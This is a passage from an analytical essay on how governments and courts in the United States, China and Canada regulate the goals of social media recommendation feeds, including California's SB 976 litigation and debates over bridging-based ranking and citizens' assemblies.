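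The distinction is harder to apply to a formula that combines both kinds of judgement. In the earlier example, post A overtook post B once the company gave its quality rating a weight of 1.5. The predicted likes and replies reflect the user, the quality rating reflects the company's view, and the order depends on both. SB 976 can still work here, because the company can keep the quality rating and drop the personal predictions. But it is less clear that the original feed only reflected the user. A company might add a quality or bridging term to strengthen its claim to constitutional protection.

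Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, explains that the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations told the appeals court that the law violates the rights of teenagers as well as companies. Davila's answer to this argument was that minors can search for what they want. Searching helps a teenager who knows what she is looking for, but she cannot search for a musician she has never heard of.

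The ruling is preliminary, and Davila said that further facts could change the outcome. He did not decide whether feeds harm teenagers enough to justify the law, because he found no expression to protect and so California did not have to justify it. Later in August he also refused to suspend the feed rules during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). Meta had said the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" to minors (MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026). In October California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the restrictions (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

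### Which American rules survive

Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, sees the ruling as a template for other states. New York already has a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act. Its final rules restrict feeds based on a minor's past likes and engagement, ban notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m., and require age checks (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). NetChoice has asked a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect on 25 January 2027 (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January*, 2026). It has also challenged New York's requirement that platforms display warnings about addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*).

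| State rule | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, viewpoints | Do not demote posts for their viewpoint | Supreme Court reasoning is strongly against applying it to main feeds |
| California, feeds | No profiled feed for minors without a parent's consent | California may enforce it while the companies appeal |
| California, private accounts | Minors' accounts private by default | Courts have left it in place |
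| California, like counts | Hide them from minors by default | Blocked |
| California, notifications | Limit those sent to minors at certain hours | Blocked |
| New York, feeds | No feed based on a minor's past engagement without a parent's consent | Due in January 2027; NetChoice has sued |
| New York, warnings | Display warnings about addictive features | NetChoice has sued |

California can therefore stop a platform from using a teenager's likes to choose the posts she sees, but cannot make it hide how many likes a post has. The Ninth Circuit treated the like count as speech with a particular content, which made the rule about hiding it much harder to defend. Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds* reports that the court also thought California could have used less restrictive means.

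All the rules that California can now enforce concern minors, and parents can waive them. Courts may be less willing to accept similar limits for adults. Davila's reasoning would extend to adults, because the comparison of a feed to a mirror doesn't depend on the user's age. But if a higher court decides that personalised feeds are speech, a state would have to justify its limits, and protecting children is one of the stronger justifications. Some courts have been receptive to it. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for Ohio sided with the state on its law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision that Masnick and Gellis' technology site strongly criticised.

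The Supreme Court's opinion leaves more room for laws that aim at competition. The Court distinguished Texas's law from an earlier rule that made cable companies carry local television stations. That rule survived because the government wanted to save local broadcasting for households without cable and was not trying to balance opinions. A law that opened platforms to independent ranking services could have a similar justification, provided lawmakers did not favour services with particular values. McBrien (2024) reads the decision as protecting mainly a platform's enforcement of its content rules (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*). McBrien works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in the SB 976 case.

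### Suing over the design

People can also challenge a feed in court after it has caused harm, without asking a legislature to choose its aim. In 2023 attorneys general from across the United States sued Meta over features of Instagram and Facebook that they say drive children to use the platforms excessively. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal and refused to stop the trial, which was due to start that week, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026).

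Meta relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court said that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not make a company immune from being sued. This was a procedural victory for the states, and Meta could still raise the defence at trial.

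Other plaintiffs have done less well. In November 2026 a California appeals court declined to revive claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the court agreed the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance over children's mental health.

In these cases, a platform that argues its feed is its own expression may gain First Amendment protection but lose the protection of Section 230, because that law covers other people's content. The law firm Crowell & Moring had expected that a company losing one protection would gain the other, but its *The Pipe, Not the Posts* says Davila's ruling calls this into question. A court could decide that recommending a video is the company's own conduct, so Section 230 does not apply, but that it conveys no message, so the First Amendment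 does not apply either.

A successful design lawsuit might make engagement ranking more expensive, but it would not establish what should replace that ranking. A court could order a company to reduce a specific harm, and a settlement could include ranking changes that no legislature had required. Attorneys general would then have considerable influence over a feed's values and would negotiate them largely in private.

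### China's official aims

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, require services to promote particular values as well as limit harm. Article 6 requires them to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", officials' phrase for uplifting content in line with the Communist Party's views. Article 11 requires them to display such content prominently on home pages, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up windows. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

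Article 17 also gives users some rights. Services must offer either recommendations that are not based on personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. They must also let people choose or delete the labels used to target them, which the EU's right to a non-profiled feed does not include. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state.

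Fines under these rules are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the authorities have stronger powers. In April 2018 they closed Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app owned by ByteDance. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for content that conflicted with socialist values and promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The closure showed ByteDance's managers that the government's wishes mattered, even without a precise legal standard.

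The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, ran an enforcement campaign on algorithms in 2022. It ran another with three other agencies from November 2024 to February 2025. The second campaign targeted "information cocoons", the Chinese term for feeds that keep showing people similar content. Companies had to stop pushing large amounts of near-identical content and offer more variety, as the European Commission later asked of TikTok.

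The campaigns and rules produced visible changes, including public registration and switches for personalised recommendations. Their effect on ranking is much harder to see. In 2025 Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, published an explanation of its algorithm, which in simplified form ranks by the same kind of weighted sum that X uses. "Mainstream values" could influence the weights, the filters or the posts that staff promote by hand, but the formula does not show how much.

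Official content was already prominent before the rules. Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan found in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (2022) that accounts linked to the government produced a large share of the videos on Douyin's trending page. Most of these videos were not about politics, and the accounts used short, bright clips to attract attention. The state had gained visibility partly by adapting to a system that rewarded engagement. A count of official videos after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence of the rules' effect without a comparable count from before.

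China's experience weakens the claim that no government can influence what a feed optimises for. A state that can close an app does not have to persuade the company how to weight its ranking. But China's experience is poor evidence that a state can make feeds better for users, because outsiders cannot freely test whether compulsive use fell or feeds became more varied. The rules' aims are also so vague that officials can use the same rule against a stream of dieting videos and against criticism of the government.

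### Canada's limit on the regulator

Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 extended broadcasting law to online services such as Netflix, Spotify and YouTube. It lets the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, impose conditions about the "discoverability" of Canadian programmes, including original French-language programmes. But the regulator may not use this power to require "a specific computer algorithm or source code".

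The regulator can still set an outcome and leave the method to the company, as Moehring and colleagues recommend. Ian Scott, then the regulator's chairman, told senators in 2022 that he would not manipulate an algorithm himself but would want companies to do so to produce a particular result. Critics took this as an admission that the ban meant little. If an order required 30% of a service's recommendations to be Canadian, the company would have to change its ranking, even if the regulator wrote none of the code.

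YouTube warned that such a rule could harm the creators it was meant to help. Suppose YouTube recommends a Canadian comedy video to 100 people and 20 watch it. To meet a target, it then recommends the video to 400 more people who are less interested in comedy, and 8 of them watch. The video has gained viewers, but the share of people who watch it when it is recommended has fallen from 20% to 5.6%. A model that learned from the lower figure might recommend the video less in other countries. YouTube could avoid this by leaving the compulsory recommendations out of the training data, but whoever writes the order would have to anticipate the problem.

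The Canadian government later told the regulator not to impose requirements on social media creators' programmes, and to prefer rules that minimise changes to algorithms. The Act is therefore aimed much more at professional music and television than at posts in a social feed. It is also easier to decide whether a song is Canadian than whether a post is constructive. Even so, a quota for Canadian songs favours some lawful expression over the rest, and American courts would treat that preference with suspicion.

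### Is bridging neutral?

Bridging attracts lawmakers because it seems to avoid choosing sides. Critics such as Clyde reply that it would favour moderate opinions over movements for change. The civil rights movement is an example. In a 1966 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Martin Luther King.

Suppose the left and the right each make up 45% of a feed's users, and a minority that belongs to neither makes up 10%. The feed scores each post by the lowest approval in any group it counts, so the choice of groups affects the minority.

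| Post | Left | Right | Minority | Score with two groups | Score with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint that police mistreat the minority | 35% | 15% | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| Appeal to stop talking about the police | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Photograph of a dog | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The dog post ranks first whether the feed counts two groups or three. If it counts only left and right, the appeal for silence scores far higher than the complaint. Counting the minority as a third group lets it block the appeal, which then ranks below the complaint. But the complaint's score stays at 15%, because recognition lets the minority block other people's posts without making its own more widely visible.

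A feed can avoid this problem by scoring how people write instead of who approves, as *Uprank Bridging* did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. King's speeches contain a lot of reasoning, respect and personal stories, so such a feed might have promoted them to people who disliked him. But it could also disadvantage people who are angry for good reason. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also ranked posts expressing moral outrage lower. If a factory ignores safety warnings and a worker dies, a calm statement from the owner could outrank an angry one from the worker's family.

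Automated judgements of tone can be unfair in other ways. Maarten Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets and found that they were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Newer language models may do better, but a regulator that required a civility score would have to check for this kind of error.

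Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging should change how people conflict, not whether they do. On this view, an activist could still demand radical change, and would reach more people by explaining the demand than by insulting those who reject it. Ranking a post lower doesn't remove it, so the activist's followers could still find it. The present system isn't neutral towards minorities, because a feed that rewards hostile replies can reward attacks on them. Fewer attacks might make some people more willing to speak.

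This is a good reply to the claim that bridging must suppress dissent, but it needs evidence for each ranker. Researchers could write pairs of posts that make the same demand in a calm and an angry tone, and other pairs that make a moderate and a radical demand in the same tone. A ranker that changes how people conflict without suppressing dissent should rank the calm post above the angry one, but rank the moderate and radical posts about equally. A ranker based on approval would probably fail the second test, because most people reject radical demands however politely they are worded. Researchers could also compare how widely posts by minority authors spread under the old and new rankings.

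Passing both tests would still not make bridging neutral. Someone who thinks a society is basically fair will value calm disagreement more than someone who thinks it is unjust and that only disruption will change it, and both can accept democracy. A law that requires bridging therefore needs a better justification than the claim that bridging is neutral.

### Users and citizens' panels

Letting each user choose avoids much of this dispute and fits American law fairly well. SB 976 exempts posts from creators whose content a minor has expressly requested, so the state limits recommendations based on guesses about what she wants but not those based on her stated choice. But few people change their settings, so someone still has to choose the default for the rest.

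Ovadya would let a citizens' assembly choose a feed's values. Unlike a survey, an assembly gives people time to learn about the trade-offs before they decide. Its members could see the results of feed trials and consider, for example, whether a small fall in polarisation is worth a slightly worse experience on the platform. They could also hear from minorities who expect to lose reach, and decide which groups a bridging system must count.

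Meta has shown that a platform can hold such discussions on a large scale. In December 2022 it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual-reality spaces. But Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the results. A company could ask such a forum to choose between two settings the company already likes, and never ask it whether the feed should maximise engagement at all. An assembly would have more authority if an independent body set its agenda and the company had to adopt its decision or publicly explain why not.

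A randomly selected panel can outvote a minority as easily as a parliament can, and a panel from one country has no obvious right to choose for another. Separate national panels might choose different aims, but platforms could handle this because they already vary features by country. The panels would have to meet again, because creators will learn to exploit whatever measure the panels choose.

In the United States, letting a citizens' panel choose a feed's aim would not remove the constitutional problem. If a state ordered a platform to adopt the panel's aim, a court would review the order much as it would if legislators had chosen the aim themselves. A platform could still adopt the aim voluntarily, and that choice would probably be protected speech.
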